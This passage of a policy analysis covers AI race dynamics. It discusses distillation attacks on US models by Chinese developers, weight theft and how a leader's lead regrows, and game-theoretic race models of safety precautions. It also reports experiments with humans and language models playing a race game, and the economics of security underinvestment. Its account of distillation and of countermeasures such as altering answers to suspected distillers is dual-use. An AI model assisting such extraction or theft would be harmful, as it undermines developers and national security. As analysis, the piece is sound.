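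Researchers outside government are less sure how much distillation helps. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI examined an earlier accusation by Anthropic in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three of the six companies. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of them, which Lambert thinks would have had a negligible effect. He estimates that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 20 billion his institute used for a comparable stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He still doesn't consider distillation crucial to these companies' success, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

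Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute. This would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. The reduction varies greatly by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the reduction in basic training compute was several-fold on a science test but at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Very small models lose much of the original's ability. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled version with 32 billion weights 62.1 percent, and the smallest version, with 1.5 billion, 33.8 percent.

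*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, is more sceptical. The developer argues that the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can give it a head start but can't replace the practice. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason without that head start.

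CNAS replies, in effect, that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. Their effort is good evidence that distillation helps them, but weak evidence that they depend on it, because buying answers is much cheaper than buying chips. To find out whether they depend on it, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders don't have what they would need to do this.

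The most useful recent evidence comes from American efforts to block distillation. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, although new limits on chips could delay it further. This is only one model, and the company released a smaller one in the meantime, but it suggests that losing access to other developers' models delays a developer by weeks or months rather than years.

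The April 2026 White House memorandum on distillation said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, and points to the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A developer can add its own work to what it distils, so its model can surpass the original.

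A distiller has to return for each new model. CNAS describes how MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The American companies can close accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. They can also withhold their best models, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. But once one Chinese developer has distilled a model and published the result, other developers can distil from that instead.

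Stolen weights would remove most of these obstacles. The thief could query the model as often as it liked, and no one could cut off its access. It could also use the original, stricter form of distillation, in which the weaker model learns the probabilities the stronger one gives to each possible next token. Lambert says companies don't give customers the information this requires.

### People who change jobs

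A researcher who joins a competitor brings knowledge of the old employer's methods and, perhaps more usefully, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. This helps most when the new employer already has plenty of chips, as when someone moves between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company competing with such rivals could lose much of its lead through departing staff, without any foreign spying.

Movement between jobs seems to help the United States in its race with China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers come to American companies for the compute and the colleagues as well as the pay. This American advantage could change, because Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from companies with a lot of compute to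 companies with less, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.

A new employee's knowledge of the old company's plans becomes outdated within months, but good research judgement lasts much longer. The new employer still lacks the old company's weights, code and the rest of its team, and may have to repeat many experiments to find out which details matter.

A company could therefore guard its weights file perfectly and still lose much of its lead through a conversation, a customer's account or a resignation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the protection of weights and insights on separate scales. They say a company needs to secure the weights first and then add measures for the insights, which exist in many more places.

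### What a thief cannot copy

A rival that steals all of the leader's data and software still doesn't have its computers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A thief that copies a finished model avoids the cost of the experiments behind it, but it has to run its own experiments to build the next model without another theft.

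The thief can also try to smuggle chips or rent computing time in a data centre abroad. Distillation reduces the computing it must do itself, because the American company's chips produce the training data. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* therefore recommends that the government address distillation and access to chips together.

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.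 The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than the millions of chips that Epoch AI expects in the largest new data centres. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule formally removed a category of export controls for model weights, which the Trump administration had already decided not to enforce. American export policy now relies more clearly on controlling chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than a file.

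Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Chinese companies have an interest in making the rule sound either harmful or futile, so this forecast deserves some caution. But it fits Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speeds up by less than compute increases because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

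Compute is a weaker barrier for some thieves than for others. An American competitor may have as many chips as its victim. China could reduce its disadvantage by pooling its chips in a single project while the American companies continued to divide theirs. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries' compute is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about later years, when China may make more of its own chips. A small state or criminal group could do little with a frontier model's stolen training methods, but it could sell them to someone with more chips.

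### How a stolen lead grows back

A thief can't copy the leader's compute, so the leader may pull ahead again after a theft. In the running example, suppose the rival steals the leader's weights and methods and closes the six-month gap at once. It has fewer chips and no longer has anyone ahead of it to imitate, so it then advances at half the leader's speed. (Half speed is illustrative, but Parrack's and Moonshot's figures make it a reasonable guess.) Six months later, the leader has made six months of progress and the rival three, so the leader has regained a three-month lead.

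More generally, the leader's new advantage after t months is:

gap = s(1 − r)t

Here s is the speed of the leader's research compared with today's, r is the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's, and the gap is measured in months of progress at today's pace. With s = 1, r = 0.5 and t = 6, the gap is three months. If the rival is as fast as the leader (r = 1), the leader never regains its lead.

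This is what scaling01 calls a backward-looking gap, because the leader was at the rival's present level three months ago. The rival moves at half the leader's speed, so it needs six months to reach the leader's present level. By this forward-looking measure, the leader has already regained its whole six-month lead.

If the theft happens as an intelligence recursion starts and the leader's research runs ten times faster (s = 10), the leader makes sixty months of ordinary progress in six months. The rival makes thirty, so the leader ends up thirty months ahead. Without the theft, the leader would have been sixty months ahead and the only one with the recursion for all six months.

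When the theft happens therefore matters more than whether it happens. If the rival steals everything a year before the recursion, the leader has time to get six months ahead again before the recursion starts. If the rival does so on the first day of the recursion, both sides start together. If it waits until the recursion has run for six months, it gains about five years of progress at once, unless the leader has already used its advantage to do something the rival can't undo. A company that expects a recursion in 2027 has much more reason to worry about a theft next year than about one in 2025.

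This calculation assumes that the leader finds and closes the hole after the first theft. A spy who stays inside the company can steal each new version as it appears. If the thief copies everything once a month, the leader in the example is never more than half a month ahead at today's speed. At ten times that speed, its lead never exceeds the progress that now takes five months. Stopping a continuing leak can therefore matter far more than preventing any single theft.

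*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a theft of this kind. In mid-2026, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months. China then steals the weights of Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that helps with AI research. But China has less compute, so it progresses more slowly after the theft, and by August 2027 it is behind again, by two months. This account comes from a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), who was correcting a claim that the scenario had Chinese models only one to three months behind from the start.

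The scenario rests on assumptions, so it can't show what a real theft would do. Its starting gap has held up well so far. The same commenter notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score an American model had first beaten exactly six months earlier. The slower progress after the theft assumes that China remains short of chips. If China had as many as OpenBrain, the stolen model could keep it level with OpenBrain.

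## What models of a race say about precautions

The analysis so far assumes that the leader and its rival work as fast as their chips and methods allow. But a developer also chooses how careful to be, and care takes time. If finishing second is worth almost nothing, a developer may drop precautions it would otherwise take for its own sake. Researchers study this choice with simplified mathematical models of races. Nearly all of these models deal with safety and ignore theft, but they show how much risk a rational developer might accept to win.

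### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, and many later researchers have built on it. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a precaution level s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its precaution level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its team's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

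A team that goes from full precautions to none adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, this seldom changes who wins, because capabilities usually differ by more than one point. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats every rival that takes full ones, however capable the rival is.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and avoids disaster, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, so the winner takes all.

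The name is slightly misleading, because e can be high without any hostility. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why e might be high. The first is that the competitors may be bitter rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is that the winner may gain so much power that the losers are much worse off, though this is unlikely in a race to build a slightly better fighter jet.

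Since e compares losing with disaster, its size also depends on how bad the disaster is. A company that cares only about profit might set e close to 1, because bankruptcy is equally bad for it whether a competitor or an accident causes it. If the disaster is human extinction, almost everyone should set e well below 1, even in a race for the whole market, because the loser's employees would still be alive.

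Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the cut gains the team εes/µ on average. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cut therefore costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

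es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 0.25. Both would prefer a race in which everyone took full precautions, because each would then expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.375, but neither can bring that about alone.

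Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. The risk of disaster is:

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Call it Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its precautions Δ below the leader's. It would then get s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. The leader can make the attempt pointless by choosing s = Δ/e, where the two are equal. If e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it takes precautions of only 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If e = 0.5, it can afford 0.6. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is:

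1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The risk falls when the winner takes less or when capability matters more. In these examples it rises with the number of teams.

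### Why more information can raise the risk

The teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own capability may be ahead, so gambling could put a likely win at risk. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling. In the two-team race with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, a team that knows its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/2. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, therefore chooses only 0.75, the same level that every team chose without this information, and all weaker teams choose less.

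Public information can make strong teams reckless, not only weak ones. With private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team whose rivals are all even weaker. When information is public, any leader will cut precautions if the runner-up is close behind, which is why the risk at µ = 3 is twice as high as with private information.

But public information also lets a leader see when it is far enough ahead to take full precautions. At e = 0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough, which is why public information is slightly safer than private in the second row.

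Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging them. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret in some races, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The model leaves out a lot. Each team makes one choice and never revises it. The highest score always wins, so luck plays no part once the teams have their capabilities. A losing team gets the same payoff however close it came, and it can't build its own AI a few months later and share the market. No team can steal another's capability. The model also has no separate variable for security. A higher s makes a disaster less likely for everyone, whereas securing the weights mainly protects the prize of the team that pays for it.

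### Luck, leaders and laggards

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. In their version, a team's chance of beating its rival depends on how far ahead its score is and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 52 percent of the time if m = 1, 73 percent if m = 10, and 99 percent if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model.

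More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. Luck also affects whether public information is safer than private. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier if m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6, and safer if m is below that. So even between bitter rivals, public information can be safer if luck matters enough. But it can also be riskier in a race with plenty of luck, since at m = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins only about 65 percent of the time. Nobody knows m for AI, so a government can't tell from this work whether to publish what it knows about its rivals' progress. However much luck there is, teams that know nothing are at least as safe as teams that know only their own capabilities.

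One historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a country will hurry if it wrongly believes it is behind. It is weaker evidence about precautions, since a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

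Being behind doesn't always make a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state usually waits if it is hopelessly behind or wouldn't much mind losing. A lagging state is dangerous when it badly wants to win and its technology is just good enough to give it a chance. If that state catches up, the risk falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

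In their model, safety research can also backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard draws level. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a problem in a fierce race, where both states would deploy the most powerful version anyway.

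### Races with many moves

Real developers can watch each other and change course. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a player either follows precautions or ignores them to move v times as fast. A player who always ignores them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Players tend to imitate whoever is doing well.

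If everyone ignores the precautions, everyone earns v times as much per round but keeps the earnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. The group benefits if v(1 − p) is greater than 1, which for v = 1.5 means p is below 0.33. But a careless player who faces a careful one wins the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the players end up careless even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only in this range, because above it caution spreads without regulation, and below it regulation would slow work that is worth the risk.

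These thresholds apply when the final prize is close. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and ordinary products bring in up to 4 each round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, which outweighs the income from products. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and careful players usually do better. A developer that expects a recursion next year therefore has a much stronger reason to skip precautions than one that expects it in 2040.

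*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a shared disaster only when the better of their AIs gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the danger is low, but they hold back when it is high because a disaster would end their own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

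In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can keep its work secret is more tempted to break the truce, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. Teams in the 2013 model could use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas these firms can also use it to check that their rival is still holding back.

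Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons why companies go too fast: they are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent.

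Gan attributes about 65 percent of that difference in risk to the contest, or 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to go that fast. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter to explain such a race, not how much it matters to real companies. In the same model, companies that published every discovery immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead.

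### Sharing the prize

If a winner-takes-all prize makes developers careless, they could agree in advance to share it. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. A second number, d, measures how much the companies dislike seeing the money go to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The companies then behave as if enmity were:

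e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the two-team race with µ = 1.5, e = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster was 0.52. If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56 and the risk falls to about 0.32. If they pledge the whole prize, they have no reason to race, so they take full precautions.

In a dangerous race, a company can be better off pledging to give away the whole prize. Without the clause, each company in this example has an even chance of winning and a 0.48 chance that the winner avoids disaster, so it expects a payoff of only 0.24. With a full pledge there is no disaster and each company gets 1 − d, which is better for both as long as d is below 0.76. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join the pledge as the race gets more dangerous.

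*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the idea with a different kind of model. It describes a "suicide region", in which companies rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose on average, and finds that sharing enough of the prize would eliminate it.

The main difficulty is making the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a large enough windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its promise, so the clause is least credible in the kind of race that people call winner-takes-all. It looks much better suited to a race for enormous but ordinary profits. Donations also do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's weapons.

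States could share knowledge instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Unlike a promise to donate after winning, this pact benefits the laggard while it still has something to bargain with.

### People and language models in the same race

There is little direct evidence that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a repeated race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won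 100 points, or each got 50 if they were tied.

Only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90 percent, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. If both are always unsafe, each earns about 7 on average.

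The players didn't respond to risk as the researchers had predicted. They were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor of a player's choice was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is thin. The main effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

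In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 420 records of play, 60 from each model, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

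Most of the models also varied much less than people did. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all of them, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with safe choices by both players. The design may explain part of this, because if players tend to copy their opponents, having a model play against itself will exaggerate its caution or recklessness.

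It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but got only 22 percent of questions right about how a move would change the state of the race, and 17 percent about expected payoffs. The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. In a separate test, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

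The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how OpenAI or a Chinese developer would behave. It could be more relevant if companies let language models advise them on such decisions, because a sentence in the instructions might then affect their choices more than the actual danger does. The human results are somewhat more relevant, since people still run these companies. They suggest that a developer is more likely to skip precautions after seeing a rival do so. But the players were individuals whose setbacks harmed nobody else, while a real developer has a board, lawyers and regulators, and its accidents can hurt people outside the race.

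## Why racing developers may underspend on security

In the 2013 race model, a winner-takes-all prize gives teams an incentive to cut safety precautions. Such a prize also gives a company a selfish reason to prevent theft, because security protects its own prize. But security takes time, and a company that slows down for it may never win.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose an American company is racing a domestic rival, and a foreign state is trying to steal from whichever wins. The numbers in this example are invented. Winning is worth 100 to the company if it keeps the AI to itself and 20 if the foreign state steals a copy. Losing is worth 0. Without a security programme, the company has a 60 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, the foreign state has a 50 percent chance of stealing the AI. The programme would cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, but it would also slow the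 company's research and lower its chance of winning to 45 percent.

The company's expected value is:

p × [100(1 − t) + Vt]

Here p is the chance of winning, t is the chance of theft after a win, and V is what the AI is worth to the company after a theft. Without the programme this comes to 0.6 × (50 + 10) = 36. With the programme it comes to 0.45 × (90 + 2) = 41.4, so security pays. Small changes to the example can reverse the result:

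| Situation | Chance of winning with security | Value after theft | Expected value without security | Expected value with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 45% | 20 | 36 | 41.4 |
| Closer race | 30% | 20 | 36 | 27.6 |
| Theft costs the company little | 45% | 90 | 57 | 44.6 |

In the closer race, the same delay does more damage because the rival is right behind. Security would pay only if the company's chance of winning stayed above about 39 percent. In the last case, the company keeps most of its profits after a theft, perhaps because the foreign state uses the AI for its army and never competes for customers. Security then pays only if it lowers the company's chance of winning by less than two and a half percentage points.

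A bigger prize doesn't change any of these choices by itself. If every payoff were ten times as large, security would still be ahead by 15 percent in the main example and behind in the other two. A bigger prize makes the money spent on guards and software trivial by comparison, but it increases the loss from a month's delay by the same proportion as the loss from a theft.

### Close races

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that security burdens AI companies much more by slowing their work than by costing them money. He says some employees will find it harder to contribute if fewer of them have access to the weights, and fewer people can help with each research problem if teams stop sharing their methods. Employees already complain about ordinary measures such as company phones. A ban on electronics in the office would annoy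 them more, and some might join a competitor. Companies also can't require security clearances for everyone, because many of their most important researchers aren't American citizens.

Writing in early 2025, Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a security measure that slowed research by 50 percent would be untenable. A company with a three-month lead that halved its speed would lose the lead in six months. Most measures slow research far less than that, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore add protection gradually and do as much as they think they can without falling behind, which Brundage expected to be too little to stop a sophisticated state. This is a well-informed judgement, but Brundage doesn't quantify how much any particular measure slows research. Real companies could resemble the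 main example more than the closer race.

The company in the closer race would gain a lot if its rival had to adopt the same security programme. If the programme slowed both companies equally, the company would keep its 60 percent chance of winning and its expected payoff would be 55.2, compared with 36 if neither had the programme. This calculation leaves out foreign competitors that are developing advanced AI themselves as well as stealing it. A delay shared by all American companies would help those competitors catch up.

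### Losses that fall on other people

The theft of an AI company's models can do great harm to people who don't own the company. The Cipher Brief warns that stolen internal models could strengthen China's military, and an American AI company wouldn't bear most of the consequences.

For the company that loses little from theft, the programme lowers expected value by about 12. Suppose that one of the two American companies is certain to win and that the rival has no security programme. Whichever company wins, the country gets 100 if the winner keeps its AI to itself and 20 if the foreign state steals it. If the first company adopts the programme, the country's expected value rises from 60 to 74.4, but the company is worse off because it has to pay for the programme.

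In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe how other American industries have dealt with similar problems. They point out that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. An attack could hurt these people much more than the owner. In the electricity industry, one careless company can endanger the others' supply. After a failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

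These cases are good evidence that companies can underspend when others bear much of the loss. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI developer causing serious public harm. RAND researchers also conducted 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They asked which protective measures were hardest to adopt and where the government could help, so the answers don't show whether companies spend too little. Few interviewees worked at an AI company at the time. The researchers support their claim that competition pushes companies to cut corners with former employees' accounts and earlier work by Brundage and others, so it isn't fully independent of Brundage's argument.

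### Thefts that nobody notices

Brundage notes that a company may suffer no financial or reputational harm from a hack if the public never finds out. The public is especially likely to miss the theft of an unreleased model, the kind described in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, because outsiders would have nothing to compare the copy with if a foreign state began using it.

The company may not know either, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Suppose the company in the main example has detected few thefts and wrongly believes that the programme would cut its risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. It would expect 55.2 without the programme and 44.3 with it, so it would turn the programme down, even though the programme was in its own interest at the true risk of 50 percent.

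Players of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, often made a similar mistake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can also keep their moves secret afterwards. A facilitator decides what happens, using dice and scores that include each team's "cyber power".

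Theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events in the games. Players who hadn't secured their systems often discovered only near the end that all their progress might have been for nothing. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in research while the other led in cyber power, so a late theft could quickly change who was winning. Some thefts succeeded even after companies and governments had pooled their cyber power for defence.

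The games show how easily people can neglect a threat they don't see, but not how often real companies do so. The rules themselves make security a large sacrifice, because a team that uses one of its two policy actions on defence has only one left for that turn. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the outcomes and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and none risked losing a real company.

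### Attackers who spend more in response

The small model treats the chance of theft as fixed once the company has chosen its defences, but a real attacker can respond. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The paper is about cybersecurity in general and doesn't discuss theft from AI companies. Its formula can take this form:

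odds of a breach = starting odds × h(a) / (1 + δ(a)ds)

Here a and d are the attacker's and the defender's levels of investment in AI. The attacker's investment makes its attacks stronger, which raises h. It also makes each unit of defence less effective, which lowers δ. The number s adjusts for how well the defender's AI works in general.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting odds are even and that the attacker can buy AI that doubles h and halves δ. Against a target with no AI defences, the purchase raises the chance of a breach from 50 to 67 percent. Against moderate defences, with δds equal to 3 before the attacker invests, it raises the chance from 20 to 44 percent. The attacker therefore has more reason to invest against moderate defences, where it gains 24 points, than against none, where it gains 17. Against very strong defences, with δds equal to 30, the chance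 rises only from 3 to 11 percent.

Moderate defences can therefore provoke the attacker to spend more, while very strong ones can discourage it. Bono also finds that the attacker's best response rises and then falls as defences get stronger. Moderate defences still reduce the risk, from 67 percent to 44 percent, but that may not be enough to justify the delay. In the main example, the programme is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of theft below 25 percent. If the attacker's response left the chance at 30 percent, the company would expect 34.2 with the programme and 36 without it.

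Bono also argues that companies may spend too much on some kinds of security. An attacker who finds one company well protected can turn to another, so some of the first company's protection comes at the other's expense. In an AI race, a company might even welcome an attack on its closest competitor. Companies may also spend too little on sharing information about attacks, because the benefits go to everyone. Bono bases both claims on general economic reasoning rather than the model.

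### What customers and reputation already reward

AI companies have their own reasons to invest in security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the market and concern for reputation already push companies to protect their intellectual property. Several leading companies have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to provide them. Brundage agrees that a major incident could badly slow a company by destroying its reputation. The main example also supports this view, because a company that stands to lose four-fifths of its prize has good reason to accept some delay.

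But customers have more reason to care about their own data than about the model's weights. A bank might leave an AI company that leaked the bank's documents, but it would lose little if a foreign state copied the weights. Some security measures protect both, but the bank has little reason to pay extra for those that protect only the weights.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, which means they can disrupt attacks by criminal groups and insiders but not by better-resourced attackers such as states. One would expect roughly this level whether companies were buying the protection their customers value or trying to stop states and not yet succeeding, so the rating doesn't show whether they are underspending.

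Published promises only partly solve this problem, because a company that writes its own standard can also loosen it. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' security plans, says Anthropic added a last-minute exception to its standard for insiders with access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch guesses that Anthropic couldn't meet the old version. Whatever the reason, many outside attackers could benefit from such an exception by hacking an insider's account.

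### Four ways to make companies do more

Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches and rate each for the security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and the burden it would impose:

| Approach | How it works | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
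| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies companies that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | The government offers companies intelligence, testing and help with vetting staff | Low | Low | Low |

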